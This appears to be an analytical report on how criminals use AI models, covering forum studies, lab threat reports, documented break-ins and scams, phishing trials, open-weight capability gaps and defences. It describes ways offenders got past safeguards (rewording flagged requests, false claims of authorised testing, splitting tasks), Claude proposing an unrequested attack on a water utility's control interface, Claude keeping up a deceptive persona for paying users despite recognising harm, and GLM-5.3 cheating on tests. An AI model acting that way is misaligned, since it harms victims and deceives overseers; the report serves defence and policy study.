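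Timing explains some of the rest. Dupont's data end in July 2025, and those in the first version of the Hughes study end that December. When Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026, they found that forum members had widely adopted Claude for coding since January, at about the same time as programmers in ordinary companies. The surge in advertisements that Halcyon reported falls in the same months. Talk about agents has also grown since then. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight measured a 67% increase.

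The extended study still found no major disruption of hacking. Members mostly used Claude for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, and beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. A common post announced a finished program and complained that nobody would pay for it. The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of which a language model had selected because they seemed to be about vibe coding. They had found this kind of selection misleading when used alone. But a separate count of threads that mention Claude also rose quickly in early 2026, so the increase is probably real.

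Another possible explanation is that the academics studied novices while the serious criminals were meeting elsewhere. This fits the Hughes study better than Dupont's. XSS and Exploit supplied about 45% of Dupont's threads, and Dupont's team rated almost a third of the conversations as technically advanced but still found mostly experiments and doubts. However, neither team could observe small private groups, and nobody has repeated Dupont's study on vetted forums with data from 2026.

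Commercial interest affects how companies present their findings. In ReliaQuest's press release *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026), the company's founder says AI "has changed the game of cybersecurity". The summary of the research behind it, *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026), says AI "hasn't yet fundamentally changed" how intruders work. The research is more believable than the press release because it weakens the case for buying the company's product. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues, who are academics, openly criticize the AI industry, so their finding that its safeguards hinder offenders deserves some extra weight.

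The hardest explanation to test is that successful offenders keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues answer that cybercriminals usually sell whatever works, so a real breakthrough should have led to tools and guides for sale, and they found very few. Talk about writing articles with AI also declined, but they took this to mean that the methods had matured, because members had reported successes with generated articles before they stopped discussing them. Hardly anyone had reported success with a criminal language model.

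Flashpoint claims that offenders with their own models need forums less, which would also explain the silence. This may be happening, but forum data can't confirm it if both more and less discussion count as signs of adoption.

Forum studies can underestimate what skilled offenders do with AI. One person built VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework with more than 88,000 lines of code, in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool. Check Point Research first attributed it to a team working for months, and learned otherwise only because he left his planning documents exposed. But he used an ordinary commercial product, so his success doesn't suggest that forum users are wrong about WormGPT and its imitators.

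## What AI companies and investigators find in real cases

Most offenders in documented cases, like the builder of VoidLink, used mainstream AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report such cases in regular threat reports, and outside investigators have described a few more. The companies' reports are the most detailed source on how criminals use AI, but each company mainly sees what happens on its own service.

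### Break-ins and extortion

In 2025 an extortionist used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for targets, collect passwords and break into networks. ThreatDown reports that the targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. That year Anthropic also reported that a state-backed group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets with little human direction.

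Ordinary criminals soon worked in a similar way. Anthropic suspects that several people it caught between December 2025 and August 2026 were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with victims, other companies and the authorities to limit the damage.

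In early 2026 an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. ThreatDown, reporting the case second-hand, says the attacker had no experience with industrial control systems. On the network of a water utility in Monterrey, Claude found a management interface for the control system without being asked to look for one. It recommended attacking the interface, but the attack failed.

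Outside investigators sometimes obtain an attacker's files. OALABS Research received a copy of a hacker's working directory from a server he had broken into and was using for further attacks. Uren (2026) summarises the findings in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often giving vague instructions and leaving Claude to work out the technical steps. He also edited his CV on the same server, which gave OALABS his full name and LinkedIn profile.

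AhnLab summarises another outside investigation, which The DFIR Report published in April 2026. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can operate its owner's computer. He scanned millions of targets for a flaw in web software, broke into more than 900 and stole over 65,000 files containing passwords and keys.

The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are not typical, because Anthropic picked them for being notable or new. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of these users developed malware with Claude, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. Most therefore used Claude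 to prepare attacks, and either did the later work themselves or never got that far.

The mix of accounts became riskier during the year. Guru and colleagues scored each account on the offender's methods, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages don't describe everyone Anthropic banned.

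### A zero-day exploit from an unknown model

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This one bypassed the second login step in a popular system administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. A group of established criminals planned to use it against many targets at once.

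Google inferred that the criminals had used AI because their program contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score for the flaw. The flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, a type of flaw that language models spot better than traditional scanning tools do. Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, but it did not name another model. A program's style can suggest that AI wrote it, but it is poor evidence of whose model was used, because a self-hosted model could have produced the same explanations.

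Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker released a fix. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. The criminals' errors probably hindered them too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

### Malware that sends requests to a model

Some malware contacts a language model while running on a victim's device. Attackers were using this technique by the end of 2025, according to *New Mandiant AI security report* (Kutscher, 2026). The technique lets malware create new commands as needed, which leaves antivirus software with less fixed code to recognise.

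In June 2025 the Russian state group APT28 used a program called LAMEHUG against Ukrainian government targets. It sent requests to a model through Hugging Face's servers and ran the commands it got back. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, sent Gemini requests to rewrite the program's own source code.

PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and found no infected apps in its app store. But PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini key remotely, so disabling one key may only interrupt the attack.

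When malware depends on a hosted model, the company running the model can cut off the malware's access. ThreatDown reports that the newest variants run a model on the victim's own machine, where no AI company can see the requests.

### Fraud and attacks on privacy

Scammers often use AI for routine work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, probably run from Cambodia. People who clicked on its advertisements met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to Telegram, where scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages demanding larger and larger payments. The scammers also had it write daily reports listing how much they hoped to extract from each victim. At least one user who gave his occupation as "scammer" asked for tax advice.

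OpenAI banned the accounts and estimated that the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. That estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify. A second group, also probably in Cambodia, posed as law firms and the FBI to defraud people who had already lost money to a scam, and used ChatGPT mostly for translation. In August 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

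In the dating-app case that Anthropic uncovered, Claude held the conversations itself. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio hired real people for video calls, so that suspicious users would see a live person.

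A French-speaking activist used Claude to attack the privacy of a whole political movement. The activist broke into at least 14 organisations, including some linked to European political parties. They combined the stolen data with records from older leaks to build a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could look up people affiliated with the movement by name. The activist built the search engine alone, making ordinary programming requests to a mainstream model.

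Investigators did not identify a model trained for crime in any of these cases. Such models may still have victims, since researchers at Accenture and Google Cloud have cited hackers who used MessiahGPT. A Telegram bot from 2025 fits the definition of a criminal language model, because its operator offered it to other scammers for writing dating-app messages. Anthropic (2025) listed it among the misuses of Claude, so it was at least partly a wrapper around Claude.

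### How labs find and remove offenders

Anthropic gets its leads from automated detection, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Automated detection relies on classifiers that recognise prohibited requests and answers. On Anthropic's most capable models, classifiers can immediately block requests that involve developing ransomware or copying large amounts of data out of a victim's network.

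Safeguards work best against openly malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small tasks over several sessions. A false explanation can also get past safeguards. The hacker in the OALABS case claimed to have companies' permission to test their security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past every flag by rewording the request. Uren concludes that nobody can tell lawful security testing from criminal hacking without knowing more about the user.

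Wrappers are hard to judge from single conversations for the same reason. The dating studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. Claude occasionally recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character. The accounts were easier to recognise than the conversations because most were connected to Chinese proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

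Labs therefore look for links between accounts. In one case, Anthropic found that an account logged in through the same proxies as a banned account farm, an operation that creates accounts in bulk. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In the Iranian case, Anthropic linked 16 organisations with one user each to the same developer. Banning the whole group hurts the operator more than banning one account, which is easy to replace.

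Besides checking new customers, Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Criminals could get around these checks with a trick already used against financial and shopping sites. One Russian-speaking criminal sent people to a fake verification page that passed their details on to a real site. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal took over the verified session.

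Sharing information helps when an offender uses several services. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI was seeing this more often by late 2025. The dating studio used one company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and another model to make profile pictures. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found and gave Apple and Google details that could help them identify the apps. Microsoft's investigators described attacks on hotel Wi-Fi networks in July 2026, and Anthropic connected the same method to a Russian espionage group that had been using Claude.

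### When the account belongs to a victim

When an offender uses a stolen account or key, the requests appear to come from its owner. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' ordinary traffic.

When a criminal uses a stolen key, banning the account mainly hurts its owner. The lab can cancel the key instead, but the thief may steal the replacement. Some criminals set up websites that advertised cheap access to several models and persuaded visitors to install a program that copied their logins. If a victim got a new key or signed in again, the program sent the new credentials to the thief.

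Another group, whose members spoke Russian and Ukrainian, claimed to sell Claude at a discount. It secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, stole their real Claude logins and sold those to other resellers.

Anthropic says the stolen keys in these cases came from its customers, and that nobody broke into its systems. Customers often leave keys in public code, apps or websites, which thieves search constantly. Microsoft has sued people over stolen access to its AI service, but prevention depends largely on the customers. Rapid7 advises companies to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords for their cloud servers, and to monitor how people use the keys.

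### Keeping the strongest models from offenders

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected companies. Fable, a related model for general use, has stronger safeguards against hacking than Anthropic's other public models.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, but offenders had little time to try Fable. Anthropic launched it on 9 June and temporarily switched it off three days later, when the US government restricted foreign access after learning of a jailbreak.

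Criminals have tried to reach the restricted models. The Russian-speaking criminal behind the fake verification pages stole working keys from one AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to get access to an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed. The attempt suggests that the restriction worked and that companies with special access become targets.

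### Crimes that labs can't see

A long list of cases involving mainstream models doesn't show that offenders rarely use self-hosted ones. Suppose offenders commit 100 crimes with Claude and 900 with models on their own computers. Anthropic could find at most the first 100, and its report would look the same without the other 900.

AI companies sometimes learn about self-hosted models by accident, because the people who use them also use the companies' models. A Chinese developer used Claude to write military targeting software and connected the software to a model on an internal network. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports about online campaigns against dissidents. The reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local computers, but OpenAI could not confirm that the experiments took place.

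Other kinds of evidence are less dependent on what a lab can see:

| Case | Model | Source of the evidence | Could it reveal a self-hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's investigation | Only by accident |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Anthropic's investigation | Only by accident |
| Fake dating agency | ChatGPT and other OpenAI models | OpenAI's investigation | Only by accident |
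| Mexican government | Claude and GPT | Outside investigators | Probably |
| Break-ins at 14 companies | Claude and GPT | The hacker's own files | Yes |
| More than 900 break-ins | Claude | Outside investigators | Probably |
| Zero-day exploit | Unknown | Style and content of the code | No |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | The malware's code | Yes |

All three outside investigations of break-ins found mainstream models, which is better evidence than any number of cases from the labs. But three cases is a very small sample. Even if half of all AI-assisted break-ins involved self-hosted models, and investigators were equally likely to uncover either kind, all three cases would involve mainstream models one time in eight. Investigators may also be more likely to uncover break-ins that used mainstream models. A hacker careless enough to edit his CV on an attack server is easy to investigate, and he is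 probably less likely than a careful one to set up a private model.

### Where offenders go after a ban

Only a few cases show what banned users do next, and most of them don't involve ordinary criminals. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send requests to more permissive models when Claude would probably refuse them.

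Large organisations can replace accounts on a much bigger scale. Anthropic says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool. Another Chinese AI company, Zhipu, wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the safeguards. Its employees turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

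Offenders in these cases mostly got new accounts or moved to other hosted models. But Anthropic can much more easily detect a banned user who returns than one who leaves for a self-hosted model, so these cases will overrepresent returns. The companies and the platform operator among these offenders also had more resources than someone who pays $20 a month for a criminal chatbot. A ban may stop such a customer for longer, or lead him to download a free model.

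OpenAI reported one case in which a campaign went ahead without its models. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching memes and hashtags online that hardly anyone had viewed and that did not appear to have come from its models.

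## How much a model helps an offender, and what protects victims

Case records show that offenders use AI, but not how well they would have done without it. Controlled trials can estimate how much a model helps by comparing people who use one with people who don't, or messages written by a model with messages written by a person. Nearly all the trials so far used frontier models, so the results apply to criminal language models only as far as open-weight models can match frontier models.

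### Who clicks on a phishing email

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and assigned them at random to four groups. Of those who got an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked on the link. The click rate was 54% for an email by human experts, and the same for emails that AI had researched and written by itself. Human help with the AI emails raised the rate only to 56%.

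GPT-4o searched the web for information about each target, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. Simple rewording got past the models' refusals, and the models never refused to research a target.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The trial suggests that AI can match a good email aimed at a group with very little labour, but it doesn't show whether AI writes as well as an expert who studies a single target.

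A much larger study, cited in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), had a similar result. In a test on 9,000 people at a large university, a model's emails worked as well as those of communications professionals. The emails appeared to come from inside the university. The criminal products that Lin and colleagues tested in 2023 did much worse, but most of them ran on GPT-3.5 and did no research on the recipient.

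Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. No group received human-written emails, so the trial can't show whether AI made people more likely to click. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

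This is the only trial of the group that used emails written by models from both open-weight and closed developers. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models got a click, as did three of 83 from Grok and one of 22 from Claude. None of the 40 from DeepSeek or the 33 from OpenAI's models did. Meta and DeepSeek, which both published their models' weights at the time, had the highest and joint lowest click rates. The numbers are too small to rank the models, and there is no sign in them that a fraudster needs a closed one.

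An offender may not need a criminal product either. Heiding and Lermen also sent 40 requests for scam messages to each of six mainstream models, using four ways of asking. GPT-5 and Claude complied least often. The other four, including Google's Gemini, each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one of the approaches.

### Scams that take weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the offender spends weeks building a friendship or romance online, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether a language model could build that relationship in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025).

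In one study, 22 participants each texted with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that added typing errors and delays and messaged at night only if the participant did. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) did so for the program and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the program more, and one called its company "almost addictive".

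The difference is large but needs careful interpretation. Ten other people had dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may have preferred the second. The human partners also lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, and installing a free app is very different from handing over one's savings.

However, the trial covers the most labour-intensive part of the business. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such scams, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. Senior staff always took over to extract the money, because a mistake at that point would waste weeks of work.

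All 34 insiders interviewed about AI since late 2024 reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a fully automated scam. The main obstacle they named was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Managers also told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared government surveillance, though self-hosting a Chinese model would remove that worry.

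Providers' safeguards offered little protection. A single instruction stopped the models from disclosing that they were AI. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the scam conversations, because most of the messages were friendly small talk.

### Novices who try to hack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI helps people without expert skills break into computers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants three simulated attacks to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

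AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technically trained participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with carrying out the attack. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times.

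Those results were soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running on two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. Participants in the first study had worked with a chatbot for up to eight hours on the harder challenges and failed.

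The second study included no novices, so it measures what the agent can do when someone starts it and occasionally restarts a stuck process. Also, nobody defended the simulated systems. Still, if the agent does nearly all the work, the person's skill matters much less than it did in 2025.

Results from a hacking contest suggest less benefit for beginners. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 teams without them. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams chose whether to use agents, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The contest also took place before the RAND retest.

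### How far behind the open models are

None of the trials described here used an uncensored model. One way to judge whether the results apply to uncensored models is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the capability of the closed models used in the trials.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He took the best open-weight model's score and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon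 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculates the average gap between open and closed models from an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the models by how long a task they can handle. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds the gap almost twice as large when the questions are private. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers may have trained their models on public questions, even by accident.

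For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* separates short tasks, such as exploiting one flaw, from attacks on a whole simulated network. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity.

| What the test measures | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
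| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network, mid-2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking overall, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |

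Even the largest of these gaps is under a year, and the models in the 2024 phishing trial are more than two years old, so open-weight models passed them long ago. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A fraudster can therefore probably run a model on his own computer that writes phishing emails as well as those in the trial. The uncensored version he downloads may be worse than the original, though, since forum users often complain about the quality of such models.

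### Does routine hacking still need a frontier model?

Uren argues that governments should worry less about guardrails and more about the security of the systems that hackers attack. His main example is a careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Neither was still a frontier model by June 2026, and Uren thinks the hacker could easily have got the same help by running Qwen 3.6 on his own machine.

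He also thinks open models speed up the work of experts but can't yet run a whole campaign by themselves. That qualification fits the example badly, because the hacker was no expert and left the technical work to Claude. A replacement for Claude would have to be good at that work.

AISI's tests provide a better check. In its simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (or Z.ai), got as far on average as Opus 4.5, the model the hacker had used. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which had solved all of RAND's challenges. Neither safeguards nor cost was much of an obstacle. A long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

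Uren is therefore probably right about the best open models. His claim about Qwen 3.6 is harder to support, because AISI did not report results for it. BI.ZONE also found that the most popular uncensored models couldn't write a ready-to-use attack tool, which suggests that not every free model is good enough.

A modest model does well at the translating, polishing and drafting that scam workers use AI for. It can also write simple scripts, which beginners could already copy from forums. For these tasks, an offender banned by a frontier lab loses some convenience but little capability.

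A model's capability still matters for finding unknown flaws and for carrying out long intrusions without human help. AISI's simulated company attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious.

This limit is moving quickly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, can build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but they also cite a US government assessment that found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test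 of finding known flaws.

One such score doesn't show that the gap has closed, because Zhipu had trained the model specifically on hacking exercises, and it still trailed both competitors on a test of building exploits. The company Irregular also found that the model broke its instructions in some tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as cheating, and correct answers obtained this way are weak evidence of the model's skill.

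It's also unclear how much harm GLM-5.3 has caused. A month after its weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of change and wrote that the world would have coped even with an open-weight Mythos. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The number of newly disclosed flaws doesn't show how much harm the model has caused, because defenders also use AI to find flaws.

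### One fraud, from the target to the money

Writing the message is also only one of several steps in a fraud. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack as a series of steps, using experts' estimates of how much AI changes each one. A simpler calculation is enough for the fake supplier's email with new bank details. The rates below are invented for illustration.

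Suppose the fraudster has $6,000 to spend. It costs him $2 to find a company, its clerk and a regular supplier, and $4 worth of work to write a convincing email. He can therefore reach 1,000 companies.

| Step | Assumed rate | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Find targets and write to them | $6 each | 1,000 emails |
| Email gets past the filter | 50% | 500 emails |
| Clerk believes it and orders a payment | 2% | 10 payments |
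| Payment goes through | 40% | 4 payments |
| Fraudster moves the money before a bank freezes it | 50% | 2 payments |

At $20,000 a payment, he steals $40,000, or $40 for every company he writes to. The next table shows how changing the cost of writing or the share of payments that go through affects his profit. Profit is the stolen money minus the cost of writing and $2 for each target.

| Change | Companies | Stolen | Profit |
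|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $40,000 | $34,000 |
| Writing costs half; he keeps the savings | 1,000 | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| Writing costs half; he writes to more companies | 1,500 | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| Half as many payments go through | 1,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Writing costs half, he writes to more, and half as many payments go through | 1,500 | $30,000 | $24,000 |

If the offender doesn't send more emails, halving the cost of writing them raises his profit by only 6% and doesn't increase victims' losses. Those losses fall by half, and his profit by 59%, if the share of payments that go through is halved.

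Cheaper writing does more damage if the offender spends the savings on new targets. If finding a target costs *f* and writing to it costs *w*, a budget *B* reaches *B*/(*f* + *w*) companies. Halving *w* less than doubles that number, because the offender still has to pay *f*. Halving the share of payments that go through therefore always more than offsets halving the cost of writing.

But AI may reduce the cost by far more than half. If writing became free, the fraudster could reach 3,000 companies and steal $120,000. To bring the losses back to $40,000, banks and clerks would have to let through only about 13% of the payments instead of 40%. The increase would be larger still if the model also found the targets. This is how Heiding and colleagues could estimate that AI raises the profits of phishing by up to 50 times for large audiences. A more convincing email would also increase the losses,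 which would double if 4% of clerks believed it instead of 2%.

In practice he'd run into other limits. Every theft needs a bank account that can receive the money and that investigators won't trace to him. If he has only enough accounts for two thefts, he will steal $40,000 no matter how many emails a model writes.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

The trials stopped at a click or an installed app, so they didn't measure how many losses a check on the payment would prevent. The case for such checks rests mainly on how they work, since a bank can decline a transaction without knowing who or what wrote the scam message. One anecdote also suggests that they help. A retired doctor of 85, who had clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails, told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

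In the invoice fraud, the clerk could phone the supplier before changing the bank details, using the number on file rather than the one in the email. The quality of the email then hardly matters, because the real supplier will say that nothing has changed. A call-back takes a few minutes for each change of account, and it fails when a hurried clerk skips it.

A delay before the first payment to a new account gives the clerk, the supplier and both banks more time to notice the fraud. It probably works less well against romance-baiting, where the victim has trusted the scammer for weeks and may simply wait for the delay to end. A bank that asks questions about the investment has a better chance of stopping the payment than one that only delays it.

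Banks have more reason to pay for such checks if they must bear some of the loss. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending a transfer. The sender's and recipient's firms split the cost, which also gives the recipient's bank a reason to close accounts that fraudsters depend on. The drawbacks are that banks may block more honest payments and customers may take less care. Heiding and Lermen propose making AI companies liable for losses that result from poor safeguards. That could improve hosted models, but it would be hard to apply to a fraudster who runs an altered model at home.

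Phishing-resistant login protects passwords rather than payments. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the user's device holds a secret that works only with the real site's web address. A copy of the login page at another address captures nothing the offender can use, even if the victim is fooled. This would also make invoice fraud harder by making it more difficult to break into a supplier's mailbox, where offenders can copy real invoices. It doesn't help when an infostealer copies a session after the user has logged in, or when victims send the money themselves.

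Filters that judge the text are less dependable. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten could still raise no false alarms in a sample that small. Because fraudulent and legitimate messages can be identical, Heiding and Lermen prefer digital proof of who sent an email and identity checks for people who register web addresses.

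The equivalent defence against hacking is to fix flaws quickly, and experimental evidence shows how little time defenders have. Firefox's developers publish their fixes in the browser's open source code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 work out the flaws from these fixes. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. An attacker could copy files from a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a prepared web page.

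Keeping source code private protects software less than one might expect. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 fixes to Firefox, which is open source, and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, about as many as it fixed in the previous 14 months. But attackers can learn where to look from each published fix, so finding more flaws makes it more urgent to deliver the updates quickly.

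Users and companies then have to install them, and to clean up properly after a break-in. In RAND's retest, one AI model saved time and money by using access that a different model had gained earlier to the same system. A company that removes an intruder but leaves his changes in place may make the next break-in easier.

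## Whether open weights can be released so that they resist criminal use

Developers have tried two ways to make downloaded open-weight models useless for crime. Some train a finished model so that its refusals are hard to remove. Others leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model contains less information an offender could use.

The safeguards in an open-weight model have to work before the developer releases it. A lab that learns of a jailbreak for a hosted model can change its filters the same day or switch the model off. When the US restricted foreign access to Fable, for example, Anthropic switched it off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A developer can't do either with published weights. It can publish a safer version, but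 the old copies keep working, and an offender has no reason to update.

Safeguards that are separate from the weights are the easiest to remove. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe how Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image model, in August 2022 with a user agreement and a program that blocked sexual pictures. People who ran the model on their own computers could turn the program off.

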